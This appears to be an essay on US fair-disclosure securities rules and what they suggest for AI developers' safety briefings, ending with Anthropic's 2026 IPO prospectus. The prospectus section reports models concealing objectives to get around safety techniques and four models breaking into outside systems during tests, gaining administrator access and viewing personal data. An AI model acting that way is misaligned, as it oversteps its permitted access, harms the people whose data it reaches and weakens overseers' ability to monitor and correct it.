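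The most important exemption is for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be oral, and a company that discloses something by accident can obtain it afterwards if the recipient has not yet passed the information on or traded on it. The recipient doesn't have to promise not to trade, though trading could bring liability under insider-trading law. The SEC staff say that a promise to obey the securities laws isn't enough, because the recipient has to promise confidentiality. A separate exemption covers lawyers, investment bankers, accountants and others who already owe the company a duty of trust.

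This exemption makes sense in a rule meant to prevent unfair trading, but it would greatly weaken a rule meant to inform the public about safety, because a developer could keep any briefing secret by getting the recipient to agree to confidentiality.

Government agencies need no exemption because they aren't on the rule's list of covered recipients. The SEC said the rule should not interfere with communications to them. An official who traded on a company's briefing would probably break insider-trading law, but the company would not have to publish what it had told the agency.

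Companies may also share immaterial details that a skilled analyst can combine with other facts to reach a material conclusion. The SEC calls the result a "mosaic" and regards this kind of analysis as valuable. But a company can't disclose a material fact by splitting it into pieces that seem immaterial. Heron's developer couldn't reveal the delay to an analyst through a series of hints. It could say how many people work on its safeguards, and the analyst might guess from this and from job advertisements that the release was in trouble.

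Only the SEC can bring a case for a breach of Regulation FD itself. It can seek an order to stop, an injunction or a fine, and it can pursue individuals as well as the company. Failing to make a disclosure that only Regulation FD requires is not securities fraud, so shareholders can't sue for fraud on that basis alone. They may still have a claim if something the company publishes, such as a statement about Heron's safety, is false or misleading.

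### The exemption for rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies, such as Moody's, judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They are a useful comparison for AI evaluators because they study a company's confidential information and then publish a verdict.

In 2000 the SEC allowed companies to brief credit rating agencies privately if the information was solely for developing a rating and the agency published its ratings. It reasoned that the agencies, like the press, work to inform the public, and it knew of no selective disclosure involving them. The SEC adjusted the exemption in 2009 to fit its new rules for rating agencies. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress used section 939B of the Dodd-Frank Act to order the SEC to remove the exemption. The removal took effect on October 4 of that year.

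Lawyers doubted that the repeal changed much. Gibson Dunn's *Repeal of Credit Ratings Agency Exemption from Regulation FD* (2010) argues that companies could keep briefing registered rating agencies. The main agencies had once been on the SEC's list of recipients covered by the rule because they were registered investment advisers, but a 2006 law took registered rating agencies out of that category. Companies could still brief any agency that remained on the list if it agreed to keep the information confidential. Gibson Dunn advises Moody's, so it had an interest in this reading, but Posner, in *SEC Amends Reg FD to Eliminate Exception for Disclosure to Credit Rating*, also expected little real effect.

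Companies may have become more guarded anyway. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) summarizes a study by Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung of ratings from 2006 to 2014. After the repeal, rating agencies became more likely to issue downgrades within five days after an earnings announcement. The researchers infer that companies were privately sharing less of their bad news, so the agencies had to wait for the published figures.

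They could not observe the private conversations, and Dodd-Frank also increased the agencies' legal liability for inaccurate ratings, which might have made the agencies wait for confirmation. Their explanation is still plausible, and a warning for anyone drafting a rule on AI briefings. If companies are unsure whether they may talk to an outside assessor, they will probably hold back bad news first.

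The rating-agency exemption has not been restored. The eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, which gives the text as of July 15, 2026, lists amendments in 2005, 2009, 2010 and 2011 and none since. The rule still exempts disclosures to people who owe a duty of trust or promise confidentiality, and certain communications during registered securities offerings. The offerings exemption is narrower than it was in 2000 and now covers only specified documents and oral communications. The deadlines and the definition of a senior official in the eCFR's *Definitions* are the same as in 2000.

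### Europe and Japan

In the European Union, by contrast, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information (roughly, precise information likely to move its share price) as soon as possible, whether or not it has told anyone. According to the law firm CMS, before a reform in 2026 a company could delay if publication would harm its legitimate interests, the delay was unlikely to mislead the public, and it could keep the information confidential. Article 17 also has a fair-disclosure provision, which applies when a company shares inside information with any third party in the course of business, unless that person has a duty of confidentiality.

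Since June 5, 2026, EU law no longer requires companies to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, such as a negotiation, while those steps remain confidential. The duty to publish begins with the final event, according to Arthur Cox's *EU MAR reforms* (2026). Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* (2026) describes the non-exhaustive list of final events that the EU published in July. Britain has kept the older version of the law, according to A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* (2026).

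Cleary Gottlieb's *ESMA launches consultation on MAR guidelines* notes that the reform also changed the condition that a delay must not mislead the public. The withheld information must now not conflict with the company's latest public statements on the same subject. This would be a good test for AI safety too, because it would apply to a developer that calls a model safe while holding evidence that it isn't.

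A serious flaw in Heron could therefore require the developer to publish in the EU before it had briefed anybody. The developer might argue that a test result is only an intermediate step toward a release decision, but it is unclear whether regulators would accept this.

Japan's fair-disclosure rule, in force since April 2018, is closer to the American one. A listed company that gives important unpublished information to securities firms, or to investors likely to trade on it, must also publish it. The rule lists rating agencies among the recipients. Its confidentiality exemption is stricter than the American one because the recipient must have a duty both to keep the information secret and not to trade.

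### Three briefings about Heron

Suppose Heron's developer is listed in the United States and is not conducting a securities offering. A test shows that a simple trick defeats Heron's safeguards. The repair will delay the release by at least three months and cost the company much of its expected revenue for the year, so the finding is clearly material. The chief executive describes the finding in three private meetings.

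| Recipient | On the SEC's list? | Must the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|
| A fund manager who has promised nothing | Yes | Yes, at the same time |
| CAISI | No | No |
| An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement | Usually not | No |

Only the briefing to the fund manager requires the company to publish the news of the delay. If the chief executive had wrongly but honestly thought the news was already public, the company would have until the deadline for unintentional disclosures to publish it. If the fund manager had agreed to keep the news confidential, the company would not have to publish it.

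Whether the developer may brief the evaluator hardly depends on her agreement, because a person who tests models for a living isn't normally a market professional. If she also advised a hedge fund, the agreement would matter, because it would allow the developer to brief her but not the fund's traders.

As far as is known, the SEC has never applied these rules to a briefing about an AI model's safety. The nearest official guidance is about cyberattacks. In 2023 the SEC began requiring listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, and some companies believed they could no longer discuss an incident beyond what they had reported. Gerding (2024), then director of the SEC division that oversees company disclosure, told them they were mistaken in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents*. His statement has no legal force.

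Gerding explained that a company could privately give more detail to its suppliers, its customers and other firms at risk from the same attacker. Regulation FD would not require the company to publish those details if they were immaterial, the recipients were not on the list or an exemption applied. He also encouraged companies to contact the FBI and other security agencies as early as possible, even before deciding whether an incident was material. By the same logic, Regulation FD gives Heron's developer no reason to delay telling CAISI about the failed safeguards.

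## What companies did after the rule took effect

On October 23, 2000, thousands of American companies lost the right to give favored analysts information in private. The years that followed provide the best evidence available on how companies respond to such a ban. Securities firms had predicted that companies would say less, and the SEC had hoped they would disclose more publicly. Both happened, in different companies and about different kinds of information. Some companies also kept talking in private, especially after a court decision made the rule look hard to enforce. Some borrowers may have turned to a costly signal.

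Researchers can't listen in on private meetings, so they look for the effects in share prices, trading volumes and forecasts. If a share price barely moves when an analyst publishes a report, she probably knew little that investors didn't.

### Did the tips stop?

Companies seem to have cut back on selective disclosure at first. *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2002) compared analysts' forecasts and recommendations from the year before the rule with those from the year after. The later ones moved share prices 32% less, or 28% less in the published version. The size of the drop varied with features of the brokerage and the stock that had been associated with selective disclosure before the rule, as one would expect if analysts had stopped receiving private information.

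Evidence on trading costs supports the same conclusion. Dealers charge more to trade when they fear that the other side knows something they don't. Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2001), in *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure*, found that the part of trading costs that reflects this fear fell around earnings announcements after the rule took effect, and fell most for stocks that rarely trade.

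Other market changes around the same time make the rule's effects hard to isolate. The Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. In early 2001, US exchanges also finished switching from pricing stocks in fractions of a dollar to cents, which can itself lower trading costs and reduce volatility. *Regulation fair disclosure and earnings information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) found no significant change in volatility around earnings releases after accounting for the switch.

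*A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* compares American companies with foreign ones whose shares trade in the United States, because the rule exempts most of the foreign companies. It finds that American shares became more volatile in the last quarter of 2000, while the foreign ones did not. The difference soon disappeared.

A better test compares countries that adopted such rules at different times or not at all. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll found that shares moved independently of the market about as much on days without company news as on days with it. Tips could explain this, since privileged investors would be trading on information before the public heard it. *Is news really news?* (Kitchens, Parham and Yung, 2024) found that the gap between news days and other days grew fivefold when fair-disclosure rules arrived, around 2001 in the United States and around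 2005 in the European Union. Nothing similar happened in Japan or Australia, which had no such rule in the period studied. The market crash affected all of these places, so it can't easily explain the difference.

This is good evidence that the rule reduced trading on tips. It says less about what companies did instead.

### More forecasts in public

Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found that companies made substantially more voluntary public statements about future earnings after the rule took effect. Share prices ahead of an earnings announcement were also closer to where they ended up afterwards, so investors as a group seem to have been no worse informed. Analysts' forecasts were about as accurate as before.

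Bailey and colleagues also found more voluntary disclosure, but only about the current quarter. Analysts disagreed with each other more and seemed to find it harder to forecast beyond that quarter. Companies apparently published numbers that were easy to state and would soon come out anyway, but not managers' expectations for the business two years out, which are harder to put in a press release.

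The crash makes both findings harder to interpret. In a downturn, companies have more bad news to warn investors about, and warning them early may help in a later lawsuit, so some of the extra disclosure might have happened without the rule. The comparison with Japan and Australia doesn't settle this, because it covers how share prices moved, not how much companies published.

Conference calls allow a cleaner comparison because the rule mostly affected companies that had admitted only selected analysts and investors. Companies that already let anyone listen can serve as a control group. In *Managerial and Investor Responses to Disclosure Regulation*, Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller (2004) found that the rule made managers slightly less likely to keep holding calls, but found no sign that companies revealed less during them. After the change, individual investors traded more around the calls,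 and prices became more volatile for companies that had restricted access to their calls.

When the SEC required companies to open their private briefings to the public, most kept holding them. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that AI developers would respond to a similar rule with empty statements. But companies already had reasons to keep their public earnings forecasts honest before the SEC acted. The actual figure comes out within months, the share price usually drops if the company misses its forecast, and shareholders may sue if they think it misled them.

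### Companies that went quiet

Averages don't show which companies stopped giving guidance. Wang (2007), in *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, tried to identify companies that had guided analysts privately before the rule and followed what they did afterward. Some made their guidance public, but others stopped giving any, which left outsiders knowing less about them. Companies that stood to lose more by informing competitors were more likely to stop, as the theory of costly disclosure predicts.

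Small companies seem to have suffered most. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira found that small companies lost 17% of their analysts on average while big companies gained 7%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*. They put the cost to small companies at roughly 138 basis points a year, so investors who wanted a 10% return to hold a small company's shares before the rule would have wanted nearly 11.4% after it.

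The damage was greater for companies with complex information to convey. A public announcement is a poor substitute for a meeting, where an analyst can ask follow-up questions until she understands how the business works.

The rule may not explain this finding, because brokerages cut research staff after the crash and might have dropped small companies first even without it. The finding also seems to conflict with the evidence on trading costs, which fell most for small and rarely traded stocks. But both could be true, since investors in a small company might worry less about trading against someone with a tip and still want a higher return because fewer analysts follow the company.

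*Regulation FD* (Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson, 2013) reviewed the academic research and also found mixed effects. It concluded that the rule removed the advantage of favored investors without leaving the average company's investors worse informed, but that the total information available fell for small or high-technology companies.

AI developers are high-technology companies with complicated information to explain and competitors who want to learn it. In those respects, they resemble the companies that went quiet more than the average company. But the largest developers get plenty of attention, so they would not have the problem of losing analysts. A minor developer that no outside tester has time to examine might be the equivalent of a small company that analysts neglect.

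### Private contact continued

Companies kept meeting privately with investors, which the rule allowed. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) cites survey evidence that the average investor-relations officer takes part in more than 230 private meetings a year. How much these meetings matter depends on whether anything important comes up in them.

Legal meetings are hard to tell from illegal ones because analysts may lawfully piece together small details. To address this problem, Campbell, Twedt and Whipple studied the reports that companies file specifically to comply with Regulation FD. A company that files one indicates that it thinks the information may be material, so heavy trading just before the filing is harder to explain as the result of analysts piecing together small details.

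After the rule took effect, some investors traded shortly before companies filed material news. *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* reports that 20% of the abnormal trading volume in the two hours around a filing came in the hour before it. Corporate insiders and large traders accounted for about half of that early volume. When the filing contained important bad news, the share price often began to fall in the hour before. The published version, *Trading Prior to the Disclosure of Material Information* (2021), puts abnormal volume at 21% in the hour before disclosure and 13% in the day before. The abnormal volume was concentrated in smaller companies with weaker outside monitoring.

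Some of the early trading could follow an accidental disclosure that the company then corrected within the rule's deadline, instead of a deliberate tip, though those who trade early gain in both cases.

Filings under the rule are a poor guide to how much companies say in private. *Selective Private Disclosure* (Joffre, 2023) examined 176,124 filings from more than 9,000 companies between 2005 and 2020. In 44.8% of cases, a company filed none in a given year. This does not necessarily mean the company broke the rule, since it may have said nothing material in private or published the information in a press release instead.

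Investors still seem to be suspicious. Joffre estimated how many filings they would expect from a company and looked at how they behaved when the number differed. They protected themselves more when a company filed more than expected, presumably because it seemed to be talking a lot in private, but they also did so when it filed less. When a company with a reputation for honest reporting filed less than expected, investors didn't protect themselves more, but they didn't protect themselves less either. So a company that really had stopped giving private briefings could not get investors to believe it.

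Heron's developer would face the same problem under a similar rule. If it published nothing for six months, officials and the public could not tell whether it had nothing to report, had information but had shared it with nobody, or was briefing its investors privately.

### Siebel, AT&T and the threat of punishment

The SEC's early cases went well for the agency, partly because no judge had to rule on them. In October 2001, the chief executive of the software company Siebel Systems said publicly that the market was soft and the rest of the year would be tough. Less than three weeks later, he told an invitation-only conference that he was optimistic and that customers were returning to normal. Siebel settled with the SEC in 2002. The drug company Schering-Plough settled in 2003, after its chief executive met four investment firms privately and its share price fell by more than 17%. The SEC's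 case against Schering-Plough's chief executive relied on his "tone, emphasis, and demeanor" as well as his words (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers' Private Communications*).

The SEC then sued Siebel again, over two private events in April 2003. The company's finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, met the fund manager Alliance Capital and attended a dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. The SEC said he was much more upbeat about sales at these events than the company had been in public. Two Alliance managers who had not held the stock for about a year promptly ordered 114,200 shares. A Morgan Stanley salesman told a client that the "body language was positive", and the share price rose 8%.

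On September 1, 2005, a federal judge dismissed the case. He compared Goldman's private statements with the company's public ones and found them equivalent in substance. He held that the rule does not stop executives from giving their optimistic or pessimistic impressions of facts that are already public, and that a jump in the share price was not enough to prove that the information was material.

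This matters for any rule about safety confidence, because people often convey how sure they are through their tone. Suppose Heron's system card rates its risk as "low", and over dinner the chief executive tells a fund manager that she has never been so relaxed about a launch. She has revealed no test result, and on the judge's reasoning she may have revealed nothing, even though the fund manager now has a better idea of what she really thinks.

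The ruling gave researchers a second natural experiment, in which the rule stayed the same but the risk of punishment fell. Ali and colleagues studied 3,065 stocks for a year before and a year after the ruling. They measured how much share prices moved around analysts' reports, leaving out reports that came just after a company announcement. Daily movement was 0.09 percentage points larger after the ruling. For comparison, a company's own announcements added 0.76 points to daily movement.

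To test whether the ruling caused the increase, the researchers repeated their analysis with false ruling dates of January 2005 and May 2006, and found no change. They also found no significant change for foreign companies exempt from the rule. The increase was larger when an analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management, and smaller for companies that regularly gave public guidance. A survey of 76 law-firm partners supported the idea that managers had become more relaxed about private meetings.

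Some of this may have been legal. In the 2022 version of their paper, the researchers found a smaller increase for analysts who were inexperienced or new to a company. Such analysts are less able to draw conclusions from small details, so experienced ones were probably using more of the details that companies may lawfully share.

*Did the Siebel Systems Case Limit the SEC's Ability to Enforce Regulation Fair Disclosure?* (Allee 2019) describes a study by Allee and three colleagues of investors who trade frequently. Before the rule, these investors tended to sell in the quarter before a company's earnings fell sharply, as if somebody had warned them. They stopped after the rule and began again after the Siebel case, but only among large shareholders and only at companies that had held closed conference calls before 2000.

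| Period | Enforcement | Selling before bad earnings (Allee) | Price effect of analysts' reports (Ali and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2000 | No rule | Yes | High |
| October 2000 to August 2005 | Six settlements | No | Lower |
| September 2005 to September 2009 | Weak | Yes | High again |
| After September 2009 | Renewed | Not studied | Back to the 2004–05 level |

Ali and colleagues say that the SEC brought no new case until September 2009. Allee dates the next case to 2007 but counts only two in four years, neither with a serious penalty. The 2008 financial crisis made share prices more volatile during this period, so the later years are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Still, two groups using different methods both found, broadly, that companies complied when they thought the SEC could punish them and drifted back to old habits when they thought it couldn't.

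The studies differ about what companies shared. Allee's investors were avoiding bad news, but Ali and colleagues found that the extra information reaching analysts was mainly good news. Their plausible explanation is that shareholders can sue an executive much more easily for being too optimistic in public than in private. AI developers may sometimes behave the same way, giving their strongest reassurances about safety in unrecorded private meetings rather than using those meetings to admit their worries.

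In March 2021 the SEC sued a much larger company, AT&T, and three of its investor-relations executives. According to the SEC's complaint, AT&T realized in March 2016 that weak smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts. The executives phoned analysts at about 20 firms, one by one, and gave them internal figures so that they would lower their forecasts. By the time AT&T announced its results, the average forecast was just below the actual figure, so the company appeared to have beaten expectations. In September 2022 a judge declined to rule for either side without a trial. AT&T settled that December without admitting wrongdoing. The $6.25 million penalty was trivial for a company of its size, but it was the largest the SEC had ever obtained in a Regulation FD case.

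The AT&T calls show that companies can also use private briefings to lower expectations. Heron's developer could hint to testers and journalists that the safety results will be alarming, so that mediocre results come as a relief.

### A signal that costs money

Public forecasts hurt a company if they turn out to be wrong. *Information Asymmetry and the Bond Coupon Choice* (Amiram, Kalay and colleagues, 2017), a study of the bond market, provides the best evidence on whether any company responded to the rule by paying something up front to prove its quality.

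A bond's coupon is the interest the borrower pays each year before repaying the loan. Suppose a company borrows $100 for ten years at 8%. It could pay $8 a year and $100 at the end, or $3 a year and about $172 at the end. The two are worth the same to a lender who is sure of being repaid. But a company hiding financial trouble would want to avoid the larger annual payments, because it might run out of cash within a few years. A healthy company can afford them, so a high coupon may be a credible sign of health.

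The researchers compared companies that had credit ratings with companies that didn't. At the time, rated companies could still brief the rating agencies in private, but unrated companies could not. If coupons work as a signal, unrated companies should have relied on them more after the rule, and their coupons did rise relative to those of rated companies. The researchers saw the same pattern when companies lost analysts because of brokerage closures that had nothing to do with the SEC.

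Companies in the study used coupons more when issuing bonds cost a lot, as the signaling theory predicts. A healthy company could also signal by taking short loans and returning to its lenders often, but high issuing costs make that expensive. This pattern supports signaling over the alternative explanation that lenders charged more interest to companies they knew less about. The brokerage closures don't distinguish between the two explanations, because they would also make lenders nervous.

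This result is the closest in the securities evidence to the hopeful prediction for AI, but it is narrow. The companies were already borrowing and had to choose some coupon, so they already had a way to signal. Lenders could see the coupon in the contract, and a court would enforce the payments. Heron's developer would need to find an equivalent signal.

### Evaluators who kept their access

Rating agencies kept their exemption until 2010, so for ten years they could hear things that analysts could not. *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* (2005), by Philippe Jorion, Zhu Liu and Charles Shi, found that share prices reacted much more to both upgrades and downgrades in credit ratings after the rule than before it.

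Analysts had lost their tips, so a rating change was more likely to be the first that investors heard of a problem. That could explain the effect even if the agencies had become no better at their jobs. Enron's collapse in late 2001 may also explain part of it. The agencies had still rated Enron's debt as safe only weeks earlier, which gave investors good reason to react strongly to any later downgrade.

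If the finding is right, closing most private channels makes the remaining ones more valuable. A fair-disclosure rule that exempted an AI evaluator with privileged access to Heron would make her more important to the public, provided she could publish her conclusions. The developer would also be more tempted to pressure her.

### From earnings to safety

Some of this should carry over to AI. Developers would probably publish what is easy to state, such as scores on standard tests, and become more guarded about long-term judgments. They would withhold information that competitors could use. They would also adjust to how seriously the government enforced the rule.

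The finding that companies replaced private guidance with informative public forecasts is much less safe to apply to AI developers. A developer that privately doubts that Heron is safe but publicly says it is may never be found out, because even a badly flawed model might not cause a disaster.

This check can be very slow, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that Heron is sound. Suppose also that a sound model never causes a serious accident, and a flawed one has a 2% chance of causing one each year. After a year without a serious accident, outsiders should be 60.5% sure that Heron is sound. They would need 89 such years to reach 90%, and Heron will probably be obsolete in one or two.

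Some safety claims are easier to check. Outsiders can attack Heron's safeguards from release day, and if the developer predicts that its next model will fall short of some dangerous capability, testers can check that once the model is released. The securities evidence applies fairly well to such claims because they resemble earnings forecasts, but it applies poorly to claims about hidden deception or future misuse.

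Researchers would also struggle to study an AI rule in the same way. Ali and colleagues had daily prices for 3,065 stocks and could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and no market sets a daily price on the safety of their models. If developers stopped fearing punishment and started breaking the rule, outsiders might not notice for years.

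Regulation FD doesn't restrict briefings to government agencies, so the securities evidence can't show what a developer would do if a rule barred it from briefing officials privately.

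## What developers tell investors

Anthropic could tell its investors about the safety of its models without telling anyone else until around November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq and Regulation FD began to apply to it. Before selling the shares, it had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company and its risks to possible buyers. Errors in a prospectus expose a developer to more lawsuits than errors in most of the other material developers have published about safety.

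### From private rounds to the stock market

A private developer that raises money only from wealthy and professional investors doesn't have to publish anything about its risks. Investors negotiate for the information they want, and a fund offering $5 billion will probably learn more than one offering $5 million. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

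Antifraud law applies to every sale of shares, private or public. If Heron's chief executive knows that its safeguards have failed, she can't tell a venture fund that they work. But the law mainly forbids lies and half-truths, and doesn't make her volunteer everything she knows. It also protects only investors, so people harmed by a hacked Heron would have no claim under it over a lie told to a fund.

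A company that wants to list its shares files a registration statement with the SEC on Form S-1, the main part of which is the prospectus. It can first submit drafts confidentially. Anthropic did so on June 1, 2026, and announced it in two short paragraphs, noting that it had not yet set a price or the number of shares. SEC rules allow a company to announce little more than that at this stage.

In the months around an offering, which lawyers call the quiet period, a company may not promote its shares to the general public except through the prospectus. It can still publish the factual information it normally gives customers, and it can meet large institutional investors privately to find out whether they would buy. The quiet period therefore limits what small investors can learn more than what large ones can.

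It doesn't stop people from discussing danger either. In September, while the SEC was reviewing Anthropic's draft, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said publicly that there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade.

According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which executives pitch the shares. The SEC also releases its letters to the company, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026. So the listing process already works like the mildest kind of briefing rule, which lets a statement start out private as long as the public sees it later. Readers can compare what a company first wrote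 about its risks with what it wrote after the SEC asked questions.

| Stage | Anthropic's dates | Private safety briefings for investors | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private fundraising | Before June 1, 2026 | Allowed | Whatever the company chooses |
| Confidential draft | June 1 to October 26 | Allowed with large institutions | A short notice |
| Public prospectus | October 26 to November 19 | Allowed, but must not contradict the prospectus | The prospectus and earlier drafts |
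| Listed company | Since November 19 | Material news must also go to the public | Regular reports and announcements |

Several other frontier developers belong to listed companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, so Regulation FD has covered all four for years. OpenAI was still preparing its offering in September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the law firms working on the documents. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had published its registration statement by early June, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

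### What Anthropic told investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Many of these risks are standard, such as competition and regulation. But Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Amodei has made a stronger claim elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

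Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how aligned they are. Its models also write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage if an AI system caused a catastrophe.

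The prospectus also described past incidents in which four Anthropic models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and viewed somebody's personal information. *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the intrusions lasted between 10 and 34 hours and that Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests afterward. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It had already disclosed the incidents over the summer, so the prospectus mostly repeated known information, but in a document where mistakes have more serious consequences.

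Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and hurt revenue, and that its directors must weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It conceded that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, in a passage that The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) covered a month before the prospectus came out. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reported that the company warned its views on AI policy could bring a political backlash and said it expected to keep expressing them.

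Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. This is roughly what the theory of two audiences would predict. Anthropic wants investors to think it will make money and people worried about AI to think it will make sacrifices. The prospectus had to address both groups at once, but only the investors were about to invest $81 billion.

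### Warnings that any developer would give

These warnings don't commit companies to anything. Anthropic could tell investors that AI may end humanity and start training a bigger model the next day without breaking any promise. Companies' lawyers also favor long lists of risks, because shareholders who lose money have a weaker case if the company warned them.

A few weeks before the prospectus appeared, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had spent five years talking about existential risk with few consequences, and that doing so had set it apart from its competitors. Now, it said, the company would have to describe that risk in a filing that its officers and directors would sign, for an offering that four of the largest banks would underwrite.

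Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of a security can sue if its registration statement misstated a material fact or left out a necessary one. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officials who signed the statement and the underwriting banks are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care.

But investors sue companies for making their shares look safer than they were, and hardly ever for being too gloomy. Suppose Heron's developer is selling shares, and a warning that Heron might deceive its users would reduce the proceeds by $50 million. If the developer leaves out the warning and Heron causes a disaster, it will lose a $5 billion lawsuit. A developer with a flawed model puts the chance of a disaster at 20%, an expected loss of $1 billion. One with a sound model puts it at 2%, an expected loss of $100 million. Both expected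 losses exceed $50 million, so both developers include the warning, and investors can't use it to tell which model is flawed.

Now suppose the developer could raise an extra $200 million by stating that no outside tester has ever got past Heron's safeguards. If the statement is true, the developer gains the money at no cost. If it is false, the developer again faces a 20% chance of a $5 billion lawsuit. Making the claim would then leave the developer $800 million worse off on average, so it makes the claim only if its safeguards are sound.

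So the most frightening sentences in a prospectus may be the least informative about the company. Factual statements deserve more attention, such as Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models trying to evade oversight. Even that statement is hedged, since a company with poor detection tools might also find no evidence.

Warning investors about a risk doesn't fully protect a company from lawsuits. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook over risk factors that described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen, when some of it already had. Companies therefore have good reason to report past incidents as well as hypothetical ones. Warnings become more useful to a company after it goes public, because a 1995 law that shields forecasts with meaningful cautions doesn't cover initial public offerings. For those, companies have to rely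 on a similar doctrine developed by the courts.

| What Anthropic told investors | Does it help against lawsuits? | Is it a costly signal? |
|---|---|---|
| AI could pose existential risks | Yes | Barely, because any developer could say it |
| Four models broke into outside systems | Yes | Barely, because it was already public |
| Safety may reduce revenue | Yes | Only if the company later gives up revenue |
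| It delayed training a model to prevent theft | A little | Partly |
| It will keep up its political advocacy | Yes | Partly, because it has already paid for its positions |

Anthropic took real losses over the position in the last row. It refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic largely won in a district court in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. A company that cared only about sales would probably have given in. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep some of its limits, though it reveals very little about whether Claude is safe.

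Anthropic's unusual governance looks like a commitment too. The company warned that shareholders may have difficulty replacing its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as leaving the founders largely in charge for as long as they stay. Shareholders who want faster releases will have trouble forcing them, but the founders can still choose to speed up.

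### What a delay is worth

The prospectus also contains what looks like the closest example of the public hold that signaling theory describes. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it without the developer's safeguards.

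A month matters in this industry, so the delay was probably expensive, but it has two weaknesses as a signal. First, Radar Digital points out that Anthropic didn't identify the model or say when the delay happened or whether it put back the launch, so outsiders can't estimate the cost. Second, the weights are the company's most valuable property, so a developer with no interest in public safety would still want to protect them from theft.

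On November 30, Amodei announced a delay in much more detail. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had pushed back pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve both security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The prospectus gave so few details that it isn't clear whether this was a second delay or the same one described more fully.

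*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. This gain doesn't show that the delay was cheap talk, because a costly signal is supposed to be worth sending, as education was for Spence's strong applicants. The delay is a credible signal only if it would have been more expensive for a developer with worse safety, which can't be determined from the share price.

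One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors might have thought the delay made a disaster or a government crackdown less likely, or inferred that the next model must be extraordinary if Anthropic was nervous about training it. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed.

The announcement does count against one of Mowshowitz's conclusions. He had inferred from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development by itself, and a month later Anthropic said it was doing so. He still had a point, because Anthropic committed only to a 14-day trial, although Amodei proposed that the industry wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one.

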